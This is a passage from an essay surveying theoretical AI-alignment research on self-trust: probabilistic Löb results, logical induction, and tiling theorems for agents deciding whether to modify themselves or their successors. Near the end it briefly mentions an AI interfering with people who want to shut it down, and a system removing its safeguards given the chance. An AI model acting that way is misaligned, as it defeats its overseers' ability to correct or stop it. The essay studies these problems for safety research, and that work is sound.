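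In fact P(G) is not under 1/2, so G is false and the update overwrites the file. The installer remains undecided about a fact about its own beliefs, however long it thinks. This is usually a small loss. In the comments, one of the draft's authors compared it to programming, where people avoid testing whether two decimal numbers are exactly equal.

To prove that such a reasoner can exist, the authors used a fixed-point theorem. For any coherent assignment P, let R(P) be the set of coherent assignments that are right about P in the sense above: if P(A) is strictly between a and b, they are certain of it. A P that belongs to its own R(P) is right about itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a P exists, because the coherent assignments form a suitable set and R has three properties:

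- R(P) is never empty. The interval statements that are true of P can't contradict one another, since P satisfies them all.
- A mixture of two members of R(P) is also a member. If both are certain of a statement, so is their average.
- Membership survives limits. If a sequence of assignments approaches P, and a matching sequence of assignments that are right about them approaches Q, then Q is right about P.

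The last property explains why the intervals are open. If P(A) is strictly inside an interval, then so are all values close enough to it. This fails for exact values, because a sequence can approach 1/2 without reaching it.

A graph can show what R does to the liar sentence G. When P(G) is below 1/2, every assignment in R(P) gives G a probability of 1, and when P(G) is above 1/2, every assignment gives G a probability of 0. When P(G) is exactly 1/2, the assignments can give G any probability, so a vertical line joins the two levels and passes through the point where input and output are both 1/2. With exact self-knowledge, that line shrinks to a single point at 0, and the graph jumps from 1 to 0 with no point where input and output are equal.

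### Why the repair is not an algorithm

Kakutani's theorem shows that a suitable P exists but provides no way to compute it. No program can compute any coherent P for a system that contains arithmetic. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a post of results by Sam Eisenstat and a colleague, explains why. If such a program existed, we could run it on any sentence until its estimate was precise enough to rule out either 0 or 1. A provable sentence has probability 1, so the estimate would rule out 0. A refutable sentence has probability 0, so the estimate would rule out 1. The program would therefore separate all provable sentences from all refutable ones, which is known to be impossible.

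Eisenstat and his colleague constructed a P that is computable with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. An ordinary program can approximate this P by revising its estimates forever. Each estimate eventually settles, but the program can never determine when it has.

The construction works by preventing the formal system from proving much about P. The post acknowledges that this weakens the main use of such a P for agents, which would want to reason in detail about how they or their successors assign probabilities. A commenter was less worried, as long as the reasoner has no firm false beliefs about itself and can learn from observing its own behaviour.

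The reasoner also can't be certain that it is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle. If it were, it could work through the argument about G and conclude that P(G) is exactly 1/2. It would then be certain that P(G) is not under 1/2, and therefore that G is false, so P(G) would be 0, not 1/2. A similar argument shows that it must assign probability zero to the claim that it is both coherent and satisfies the principle. The reasoner has accurate knowledge of each of its probabilities but is certain that it lacks this general ability. A parent of this kind can't approve an identical successor on the grounds that the successor is coherent and has accurate knowledge of its own probabilities.

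Good self-knowledge also doesn't guarantee good decisions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined an agent choosing between a sure payoff of 5 and a bet that pays 10 if a certain sentence is false and nothing if it is true. The sentence is a liar sentence with a threshold of 10 percent, so the agent gives it a probability of 10 percent, and the bet is worth 9 on average. But if the agent is certain that it will take the 5, the reflection principle puts no useful limit on its beliefs about what would happen if it took the bet. It can then believe that the sentence would probably be true if it took the bet, which gives it a reason to take the 5, so it never tests that belief. An agent that is certain it will reject a successor could misjudge the successor in the same way.

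Yudkowsky wrote that the work did not yet resolve the Löbian obstacle. He thought resolving it would require a version that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

### The button again

A logic that lets agents trust their successors must also avoid the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a button for a later agent to press and nobody presses it. Fallenstein studied the paradox in Christiano's probabilistic logic, and *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports that the logic does not avoid it. The paper then works out a simpler version of the paradox using a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

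Let Bₙ be the claim that agent n or some later agent presses the button. Agent n must press it if the oracle assigns Bₙ₊₁ a probability under 1, and otherwise may choose whether to press. Suppose the oracle assigned some Bₙ a probability under 1. Bₙ₊₁ would then also have a probability under 1, because Bₙ is true whenever Bₙ₊₁ is. Agent n would therefore have to press the button, which would make Bₙ certain and contradict the assumption. So the oracle must assign every Bₙ probability 1, which means that no agent has to press the button, and the oracle assigns probability 1 to somebody pressing it even if nobody does.

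As with proof-based agents, a deadline removes the paradox. Fallenstein also suggested avoiding it by ruling out goals that give much weight to the very distant future. If a press in the far future is worth almost nothing, the certainty that someone will press the button eventually is no longer a good reason to wait.

### A probabilistic Löb's theorem

In April 2013, Stuart Armstrong examined whether Löb's theorem still holds when "T proves A" is replaced by "P(A) is at least 1 − a", where a is a margin of doubt. The *probabilistic Löb theorem* would state that, for any a below 1, if the system proves

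P(A) ≥ 1 − a → A,

then it proves A. If that were true, probabilistic reasoners would face the same obstacle as proof-based agents.

The derivability conditions need small changes. First, if the system proves A, it also proves that P(A) is arbitrarily close to 1. Second, if P(A → B) is at least 1 − a and P(A) is at least 1 − b, then P(B) is at least 1 − a − b, so the uncertainties add up. Third, if P(A) is at least 1 − a, the system is nearly certain that P(A) is at least 1 − a − f, for any f above zero. The margin f is needed for the same reason as the open intervals.

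The usual proof now fails near the end, where it must show that A follows if the self-referential sentence has a probability of at least 1 − b. It shows this only for a probability of at least 1 − b + f, where f can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the probabilistic Löb theorem, so no other proof of it can succeed. Let A be the contradiction 0 = 1, and suppose the system knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It can refute 0 = 1, so it can prove that P(0 = 1) is below, say, 10 percent. It can therefore also prove "if P(0 = 1) is at least 90 percent, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the first part is false. If the theorem were true, the system would then prove 0 = 1, which no consistent system can do. Any consistent system that meets these assumptions is therefore a counterexample, so the "theorem" is false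 and its name is misleading.

The difference matters for the circular rule that approved every action in the proof-based case. Suppose an action passes if it is good or if the agent is 90 percent confident that it passes. This rule no longer forces a bad action to pass or to fail, because the agent can consistently be confident of either outcome, and the action then passes or fails accordingly.

Abram Demski concluded in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* that there is "no Löbian Obstacle to probabilistic self-trust". This is correct for individual claims, because a probabilistic reasoner can endorse its confidence in a particular claim without first proving that claim. But it can't endorse its confidence in *every* claim. Let M be a sentence that is true exactly when P(M) is under 90 percent, and suppose the reasoner accepts "if P(M) is at least 90 percent, then M". If P(M) were at least 90 percent,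 M would be true, and P(M) would be under 90 percent. The reasoner has therefore proved that P(M) is under 90 percent, which is what M states. Having proved M, it must give M a probability close to 1, which contradicts what it proved. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, trace the general form of this argument to Kaplan and Montague. The argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, and lowering the threshold doesn't avoid the contradiction.

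The limits of formal proof therefore carry over to the principle that anything a reasoner believes with confidence above some threshold is true, but practical reasoners probably don't accept that principle.

A limit much closer to the original applies to systems that combine proof with probability. Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent system of the kind they study can prove that it gives probability 1 to everything it proves. Such a system can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability of zero, so it could then prove that it never proves 0 = 1. That would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Any reasonable system should nevertheless give probability 1 to everything it proves. The limit affects designs like Fallenstein's, in which an AI proves theorems about its code and then weighs them against the chance of hardware faults. The AI could accept each theorem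 as it proved it, but it could not prove that it would always do so.

Some Löbian effects also survive in probabilistic reasoners. James Payor's lemma reaches the same conclusion as Löb's theorem from a stronger assumption, and its proof is shorter. Read □A as "P(A) is above a fixed threshold". The lemma states that if the system proves □(□A → A) → A, then it proves A. Demski's proof goes roughly as follows:

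1. A implies □A → A, since a true statement follows from anything.
2. A weaker claim is at least as probable as a stronger one, so □A implies □(□A → A).
3. By assumption, □(□A → A) implies A. Therefore □A implies A.
4. The system has now proved □A → A, so it is confident of it. By the assumption again, A is true.

Suppose two programs share the same probabilities, and each cooperates if it is confident in the statement "if we are confident that we will both cooperate, then we will both cooperate". By the lemma, they both cooperate. Demski had not shown that the proof's axioms were consistent with one another, so the result was tentative.

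### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists often model agents with logics that have no numbers, in which □A means "the agent knows A" or "the agent believes A". Löb's theorem follows if the agent can consider self-referential sentences, draws the consequences of what it knows, knows every theorem, and has *positive introspection*, meaning that if it knows something, it knows that it knows it.

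Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that four standard logics meet these conditions and become inconsistent. S5 and S4, which are logics of knowledge, include the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. KD45, a logic of belief, allows false beliefs but assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent therefore believes "if I believe a contradiction, it is true", because it believes that the first part is false. By Löb's theorem, it then believes a contradiction. A combined logic of knowledge and belief by Kraus and Lehmann has the same problem.

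Ahrenbach proposes two replacements, both without positive introspection. In one, an agent believes A only if its knowing A is consistent with what it believes. In the other, its knowing A need only be consistent with what it knows. Ahrenbach constructs small models in which the new axioms hold and Löb's theorem fails. Dropping positive introspection is also plausible for people, who often know things without being sure that they do.

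However, both replacements keep the axiom that knowledge is true, which brings back Kaplan and Montague's paradox. Let S be the sentence "the agent does not know S". If the agent knew S, S would be true and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know S. This proves S, and the agent knows everything the logic proves, so it knows S after all. Ahrenbach's small models do not include S, but Ahrenbach argues that a logic for human-like agents has to allow such sentences. The repair can work for belief, which may be false, but not for knowledge.

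### Probabilities of one's own probabilities

Cieśliński and colleagues looked for the basic laws of *type-free* subjective probability, in which a reasoner can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. Their minimal system combines arithmetic with the usual rules for adding probabilities and a rule that anything the system proves has probability 1. The system is consistent, and all its theorems can be true at once under the ordinary interpretation of arithmetic.

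The theory allows very little introspection. It becomes inconsistent if we add either the axiom "if I am certain of A, I am certain that I am certain of A" or the axiom "if I am not certain of A, I am certain that I am not". Some principles can be added safely, such as "if I am certain that I am certain of A, then I am certain of A". These restrictions apply to axioms, which the reasoner must itself be certain of. The excluded principles may still be true of a reasoner that isn't certain of them, much as Christiano's reasoner can satisfy a reflection principle that it doesn't believe.

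A stronger system adds a rule for infinite collections. Under this rule, the probability that some whole number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. The system is still consistent, but for some property it proves both that a number has it and, for each number, that this number does not. The beliefs of the agents with the button have the same structure, since somebody will press it but no particular agent does. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this defect almost as bad as a contradiction and do not trust the stronger system.

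They also tested a more realistic kind of self-trust. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that a person's probability for A, on the condition that they will give it probability r tomorrow, should be r today. There are well-known exceptions. Someone who plans to take a drug that makes people confident they can fly should not defer to tomorrow's confidence. The version for a single moment seems safer:

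P(A, given that P(A) = r) = r.

Van Fraassen considered this version of the principle uncontroversial. It is also close to what a good engineer believes about her own judgements, that about 90 percent of the beliefs she holds with 90 percent confidence are true. But it is inconsistent with the minimal system. Let A be a sentence that is true exactly when P(A) is under 1. Given that P(A) = 1, the principle requires A to be certain, but A would then be false. The reasoner must therefore give P(A) = 1 a probability of zero. Since A can be false only if P(A) = 1, the reasoner is certain of A. Because it has proved that it is certain of A, it is also certain that P(A) = 1, which contradicts the probability of zero.

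A related result is that if a reasoner follows van Fraassen's principle over time and its probabilities will not change by tomorrow, it can't be certain today that they won't. An AI that leaves its own code alone would be in this position, although it could still consider a change extremely unlikely.

Defenders of such principles argue that a rational agent must follow them, because an agent who violates them would accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Critics reply that this assumes the agent is certain of its own probabilities. Zollman (2025), in *Reflection introspection and book*, finds that the disagreement depends on whether agents without that certainty are known to act reliably on their probabilities. Designers could at least test whether a machine does so.

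One can also keep introspection by stating it differently. In *How to express self-referential probability*, Campbell-Moore adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which liar sentences are neither true nor false. Some self-referential sentences then have a range of possible probabilities rather than a single value. Campbell-Moore argues that introspection principles should refer to sentences whose *truth* is settled, and the principles are consistent when stated that way.

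When a reasoner knows its own probabilities exactly, all the resulting contradictions come from sentences that depend on whether one of those probabilities crosses a sharp cutoff. Logical induction, a later theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, avoids these contradictions by making the cutoffs gradual.

| Assumption | Does a paradox follow? | A weakening that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
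| One proof shows that short proofs are reliable, whatever the length limit | Yes, every claim it covers becomes provable | Prove it for one fixed limit, using longer proofs |
| A coherent reasoner knows its own probabilities exactly | Yes, from the probabilistic liar | Know them only within open intervals |
| The reasoner is certain that it is coherent and has this interval knowledge | Yes | Have the knowledge without being certain of it |
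| Each agent in an endless series trusts the next to press a button | Nobody has to press it | Set a deadline or give little weight to the far future |
| "If I am 90 percent confident of A, then A", for one chosen claim | Not in general | None needed for ordinary claims |
| The same principle for every claim | Yes | Endorse only particular claims |
| Whatever the agent knows is true, including claims about its own knowledge | Yes, even without positive introspection | Exclude liar sentences, or model fallible belief instead |
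| Given that P(A) = r, the probability of A is exactly r | Yes | Replace exact values with gradual boundaries |

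## Formal results on self-trust without proof

A reasoner that escapes the limits of proof would show that those limits don't bind every careful reasoner. In 2016, MIRI researchers described a program that comes to rely on its own future beliefs without proving them sound. Researchers have since studied when an agent that acts on its beliefs would choose not to change how it makes decisions.

### A market in sentences

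Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 70 percent means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 70 cents. The reasoner sets new prices every day. Its market has these parts:

- A *deductive process* publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
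- A *trader* is a program that sees all the prices so far, including today's, and places orders. It has to be efficient, which means that the time it needs on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny price change can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.
- A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit and its possible gains do not. "Possible" covers every way of assigning true and false to sentences that the published theorems have not yet ruled out.

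A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the deductive process publishes this theorem, each share the trader buys for 50 cents is worth $1. The trader's profit then grows without limit, although the trader never risked losing more than it spent before that day. A logical inductor therefore can't keep this price.

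Traders can also profit without knowing which of the sentences they bet on are true. Suppose the process has published "A or B" but will never prove either one. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5 on shares that must pay at least $10.

Standard probability theory rests partly on the demand that a rational reasoner never accept bets that are sure to lose money. Only a reasoner that knows every theorem could meet this demand, because anyone who knows one more theorem than the reasoner can construct such bets. Garrabrant and colleagues relax the demand by requiring only that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits by betting against the reasoner.

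They also give an algorithm that produces such prices. Finding them is difficult because the prices and the orders depend on each other. With a single trader, the algorithm can raise the price of any share the trader is buying and lower the price of any share it is selling, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these to keep the trader's profit on day n below 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so its total profit over all time is less than $1.

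The algorithm handles every efficient trader at once by capping each one's losses and merging them all into a single trader. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, so the algorithm only has to set prices that the merged trader can't exploit.

### Learning to rely on a formal system

A logical inductor often becomes confident in theorems long before the deductive process proves them. If an efficient program can generate a sequence of provable sentences, then the price of sentence n on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

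The same effect applies to the question that stops a proof-based agent. Let T be the consistent formal system behind the deductive process, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. Then, as n increases,

Pₙ("T has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols") → 1,

where Pₙ is the inductor's probability on day n. The inductor becomes nearly certain that T will not produce a contradiction within any length it might care about. Its probability for the unlimited claim "T is consistent" settles somewhere strictly between 0 and 1, because T's axioms never rule out a nonstandard number that encodes a contradiction.

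A proof-based parent can approve only systems weaker than its own, but an inductor that receives theorems of Peano arithmetic can become as confident in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which is much stronger, as in Peano arithmetic. Given an efficiently generated sequence of inconsistent systems, the inductor also becomes nearly certain by day n that system n is inconsistent, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then. Its confidence in set theory therefore doesn't come from presuming every system consistent until somebody finds a contradiction.

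### Knowledge of its own prices

The inductor also learns what its own prices are. Given an efficiently generated sequence of sentences Aₙ and an interval from a to b, it is nearly certain, and correct, about whether the price Pₙ(Aₙ) is inside the interval, unless the price is within a small margin of a or b. The margin and the remaining doubt both shrink to zero as n grows. This resembles the 2013 reflection principle, but here a program can compute the probabilities.

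A probabilistic liar sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is below p, and its price approaches p as n grows. If p is 80 cents, traders buy when the price is lower, because a share will pay $1, and sell when it is higher, because a share will pay nothing. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below.

### Confidence now, given confidence later

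The results closest to the Löbian obstacle concern future beliefs. Let m be a later day, such as 10n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Pₙ(Aₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(Aₙ)],

where Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n and the difference between the two sides vanishes as n grows. In words, the inductor's confidence today matches the confidence it expects to have later, on average. If it already expected to become more confident, it would raise its confidence now. Their self-trust theorem then states, roughly, that

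Pₙ(Aₙ, given that Pₘ(Aₙ) > p) is at least p,

again apart from an error that vanishes. In words, if the inductor supposes that it will later be more than p confident in a claim, it is at least p confident on that supposition.

For example, let Aₙ be the claim that disc routine number n never writes to a protected file. The inductor assigns Aₙ a probability of 50 percent today. It expects further computation to move that probability to either 96 percent or 4 percent, with equal chances, so the average is still 50 percent. By the theorem, its probability today for Aₙ, conditional on its later probability being above 95 percent, is at least 95 percent, even though it can't yet identify the argument that would lead to the increase.

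A trader could profit if a logical inductor put the chance that a routine is safe below 95 percent, given that its later confidence in the routine's safety will exceed 95 percent. Suppose its prices implied only 80 percent, with a share that pays $1 if the later confidence exceeds 95 percent priced at 50 cents, and a share that pays $1 if the routine is also safe priced at 40 cents. The trader buys one 40-cent share and sells 0.95 of a 50-cent share for 47.5 cents, which leaves it 7.5 cents ahead. If the later confidence does exceed 95 percent, the trader can sell the share it bought for more than the 95 cents it owes. Otherwise both shares are worthless and it owes nothing. The trader can repeat this for one routine after another, so a logical inductor cannot keep making this mistake.

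A proof-based parent needs to infer "this action is good" from "my successor will prove that this action is good", but Löb's theorem blocks this inference. If a logical inductor expects to be 95 percent confident that an action is good, it can be 95 percent confident now, without proving anything about its own soundness.

Liar sentences are the exception. Suppose Aₙ is true exactly when its price on day m is below 50 cents. If the later price is 50 cents or more, Aₙ is false, so the inductor should not defer to its later confidence. The exact theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp cutoff with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above p. If the inductor supposes that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, it gives Aₙ a probability near zero. If it supposes only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it gives Aₙ about 50 percent.

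### Why nobody could install one

These theorems describe what happens eventually. Prices could be absurd for the first billion days without breaking the definition, since a trader that profits from finitely many mistakes makes only a finite profit. No program can work out in general when the prices will become reliable. This is a serious gap for a parent deciding today whether to install a particular successor, because the parent could be badly wrong about any single case without contradicting the theorems.

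The algorithm also requires far more computation than any real machine can perform. Each day, it searches through possible lists of prices until it finds one that works against the merged trader. Garrabrant and colleagues called its running time "abysmal" and compared the algorithm with Solomonoff induction, an ideal that no machine can run but that resembles practical methods for combining many models' predictions. They suggested restricting the traders to very fast programs and finding approximate prices with the methods used to train neural networks. They wrote that whether this would work was an empirical question nobody had tested.

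The guarantees also depend on a deductive process that never outputs a contradiction. Developers of a trained system have no comparable source of feedback, because training data and human ratings contain errors.

Finally, a logical inductor has beliefs but no rule for acting on them. To choose between *archive* and *wipe*, an agent has to consider what would happen under each choice. If its program will in fact choose *archive*, then "this program chooses *wipe*" is a false mathematical statement, and the inductor's probability for it goes to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that beliefs conditional on such a statement are sensible. Their self-trust theorem covers only the same algorithm after more computation, so it doesn't justify trust in a successor with different code.

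### Evidence that a proof exists

Vanessa Kosoy had earlier tried to design a reasoner that could trust *other* agents. In *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, an agent called Lucy acts only on proofs. Lucy learns that another agent, Kurt, has proved a theorem in the same formal system that Lucy uses, but Lucy does not have the proof. Lucy cannot conclude that the theorem is true, although most people in that position would believe it.

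Kosoy's scheme assigns a sentence a probability q by weighing its proofs against its refutations. The weight of each proof or refutation halves with every extra bit of length. Each proof adds a penalty of its weight times (1 − q)², each refutation adds a penalty of its weight times q², and q is the value that minimizes the total penalty. If the only evidence were a 10-bit proof and a 12-bit refutation, the proof would have four times the weight and q would be 0.8. The scheme therefore gives usable answers even in an inconsistent system, where every sentence has both a proof and a refutation.

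Evidence can also concern the probabilities themselves. A proof that the sentence's probability is at least 0.9 adds a penalty only when q is below 0.9. If this proof is the only evidence, the scheme gives the whole range from 0.9 to 1 as its answer. So Lucy can count evidence about what other evidence supports, which ordinary proof does not allow in general.

One reader objected that strong evidence of strong evidence for a claim may not be strong evidence for the claim itself. Kosoy replied that the strengths multiply, so two steps of strength 0.9 leave 0.81. Another reader asked why Lucy could not just assume that it was sane, as people do. Kosoy answered that a special rule for self-modification would be too narrow, because it would not apply if Lucy broke into a more powerful computer and programmed it to be the successor.

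This is a good reason to want a general account of trust, but the scheme gives weaker support than logical induction. Kosoy had not yet checked that its probabilities followed a version of the ordinary addition rule, and the time needed to calculate them grows exponentially with the maximum length of the evidence.

### Agents with no wish to rewrite themselves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the decision that logical induction leaves out. They define one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance and a specified set of possible modifications. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them trusts its own later selves, and so has no motive to change those properties. The definition of trust also covers people deciding whether to leave an AI alone, and an AI deciding whether to interfere with people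 who want to shut it down.

Many ways of making decisions fail this test. Suppose a perfectly reliable predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. But an agent that decides after seeing heads will refuse, because paying can now only lose money. Before the flip, it would therefore have wanted to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

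*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole *policy* (an action for every possible observation) at once to maximise expected utility.

Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem is about this version. For every policy π that includes self-modification, there is an *effective policy*, eff(π), which has the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. In their example, one robot rewires its own circuits with a soldering iron. The other only pretends to, then behaves as the rewired robot would have. They assume that the world is fair, in the sense that only outward behaviour affects utility:

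E(u, given π) = E(u, given eff(π)).

UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Any self-modifying policy is exactly as good as its effective policy, so it can't be strictly better than every policy without self-modification.

The result is sound, but its assumptions remove most of the problem. The agent can pick any policy, so it has no use for a successor that could find better actions than its present program can compute. The prospect of such a successor is the main reason anyone expects AI systems to improve themselves. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for a related reason. A single calculation fixes everything in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

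### The assumption that carries the weight

An earlier version, UDT 1.0, is more realistic because it chooses each action only when it is needed, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere. As a result, its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and it can't remember the first when it reaches the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice is red with probability r, it expects 5r dollars from red and 10(1 − r) dollars from green, so it presses red whenever r is above two thirds. Such an agent would gladly rewrite itself to press green both times.

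A theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases. Demski and colleagues first assume that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then so is each of its actions. The theorem follows easily, but they reject it because the agent's trust then comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". Their main theorem uses five other assumptions:

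- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modification changes the agent's response to one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: forcing a response is worth exactly as much as the same outward action when the agent would give that response anyway.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will choose the action with the highest expected utility, though it need not know which action that is.
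- *Action Coordination*: it is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination of present and later actions.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: it expects a later choice made by maximising to be worth at least as much as the best combination of actions it can name now.

Suppose the agent considers a modification that would force a later action. Fairness implies that this modification is worth the same as some combination of ordinary actions, and so no more than the best combination. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the agent expects at least as much from acting well now and leaving the later choice to maximisation. The assumptions about coordination and knowledge imply that the agent will do this if it does not modify itself. So no self-modification is strictly better than staying unmodified.

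Most of the trust comes from an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, which rules out an installer's doubt that its later self will correctly calculate what is best. Suppose an installer with this doubt must decide how its later self will respond to a full disc. Forcing *archive* is worth 10. If the installer leaves the choice open, its later self will choose whatever it then calculates to be best, but the installer sees a 10 percent chance that a miscalculation will lead to *wipe*, which is worth 0. Leaving the choice open is then worth only 9, so the installer forces *archive*.

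Demski and colleagues criticise the assumption themselves. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent doesn't have to predict its successor's choice, which is an advance on UDT 1.1, but it must already value that choice as highly as if it could predict it. The theorem shows that this belief leads to trust, but not how an agent could come to hold it on good grounds.

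Logical induction is an obvious place to look for such grounds, because it gives an agent reasons to defer to its later thinking. But an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses what it learns from further thought unless it has a good reason not to.

They illustrate this with a biased coin in the predictor's game, where the agent sees some practice flips before the real one. If the predictor asks what the agent would have done after those same flips, the agent should use them, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. Nobody has yet built a version of logical induction that makes this distinction for conclusions the agent reaches by thinking.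 Sam Eisenstat has proposed one that treats each change of belief as an observation, but Demski and colleagues consider it incomplete.

### Weakening the assumption

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to misjudge its later choices. If the agent undervalues them by at most ε, then no self-modification looks more than ε better than the best ordinary action. The paper also shows that if an agent learns over repeated rounds, its *average* error approaches zero, so it doesn't need to start with perfect knowledge of its later choices.

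An agent's average error rate can approach zero even if it never stops making serious errors. Suppose it makes one in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After a million rounds it has made 1,000 such errors, or 0.1 percent, and after a trillion rounds the share is 0.0001 percent. If the agent makes a permanent change to itself in one of those rounds, later learning may not repair the damage.

The learning result also needs a further condition, such as that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. If that fails, a weaker condition on the action the agent actually chooses still prevents a lasting preference for self-modification, but the agent may settle on a policy that isn't the best one. To reach the best policy without such conditions, it has to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, ever more rarely but infinitely often. It can do this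 without making any irreversible change to its own code, but an installer with *wipe* among its options would have to erase the disc again and again.

The follow-up leaves open what happens if the successor forms its beliefs by a separate process. Parent and successor would then have separate sets of prices, and the proof relies on their sharing one. This case matters most for an AI that designs a new AI. The follow-up suggests that a mechanism from Demski's 2025 paper *Communication & Trust* might help. *Understanding Trust project update* describes that paper as an incremental improvement. According to *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile at the research training programme MATS, Demski now gives perfecting decision theory a lower priority and is asking when one logical inductor, representing human scientific and philosophical progress, should trust another that represents progress by AI.

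### The case for continuing

Demski lost interest in the proof-based approach to tiling because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. Demski would have researchers prove that a whole system has certain safety properties and that these properties tile, rather than have an agent prove that each action is safe. The researchers would then check what happens when the assumptions hold only approximately. The argument for this work applies even if an AI is not allowed to rewrite itself. If a system would remove its safeguards given the chance, its operators must ensure it never gets one, so they are better off with safeguards it has no motive to remove.

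In late 2024, Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier tiling research who was still working on the problem. Four students joined the project in January 2025, and *Understanding Trust overview presentations* records that most of the group planned to continue. Demski thought the results were still a long way from yielding any advice that was not already obvious.

One critic preferred to study systems whose learning algorithm stays fixed while what they learn becomes very powerful. Such systems are closer to present deep learning than fully self-modifying systems are, and guarantees about them might be easier to find. Demski answered that training could still produce something inside the system with its own preferences about self-improvement, and nobody knows how to rule this out. This possibility is a reason to worry about trained systems, but it also makes the tiling theorems harder to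 apply to them, since the theorems require a known decision rule.

### From an ideal reasoner to a trained one

The broadest form of the carry-over claim is that every robust reasoner will face the obstruction that stops proof-based agents. Logical induction is a counterexample, at least for trust in one's own later beliefs, and a counterexample doesn't have to be practical. Logical induction also handles self-referential sentences explicitly, so it doesn't succeed by avoiding them.

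But the Open Philanthropy adviser referred to *practical* robust reasoners. A practical system would have to give up some of what the theorems depend on, such as the merged trader or unlimited time to correct mistakes, and its self-trust might fail as a result. That failure would come from limited resources or poor training rather than from the Löbian obstacle. More data or computing power might reduce it, whereas no amount of either lets a consistent formal system prove its own soundness.

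*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that an agent that must verify each proposed change to itself faces a limit that better measurement could not remove. The argument is self-referential, like the one that rules out a perfect halting checker. According to the paper, the limit no longer applies if the agent considers only finitely many proposals and evaluates them for a bounded time. Every real developer already works within bounds of this kind. So the paper is good evidence against a verifier that is right about all possible changes, but much weaker evidence that an agent will misjudge the few dozen successors it actually considers.

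None of these results guarantees that a trained system will trust itself to the right degree. A neural network's stated confidence is not a price that efficient traders have failed to exploit, and nothing in ordinary training makes the network value its successor's choices correctly. We could apply Demski and colleagues' theorem to such a system only if we had grounds to think that it met their assumptions. The self-trust theorem does suggest that developers could measure how often the claims that a system later holds with 95 percent confidence turn out to be true.

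## Trusting one's own reasoning on the evidence of its record

People mostly judge their own reliability without theorems. A doctor who has made a thousand diagnoses and learned how the patients fared has grounds for trusting her next one and some idea of where she tends to go wrong. Christiano argued that a capable AI could judge itself and its successors in much this way. The Open Philanthropy adviser who doubted that the limits of formal proof carry over to practical reasoners endorsed his argument, and reported having reached the same view through detailed analysis. Soares also thought that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the problem, partly because people more or less trust themselves most of the time.

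### A successor's value as one more estimate

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano imagined an agent, A, that is deciding whether to create another agent, B. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Whether A should create B depends on how much good A can expect if B exists.
2. That expectation is a quantity to estimate, like the cost of a bridge or the result of a long calculation.
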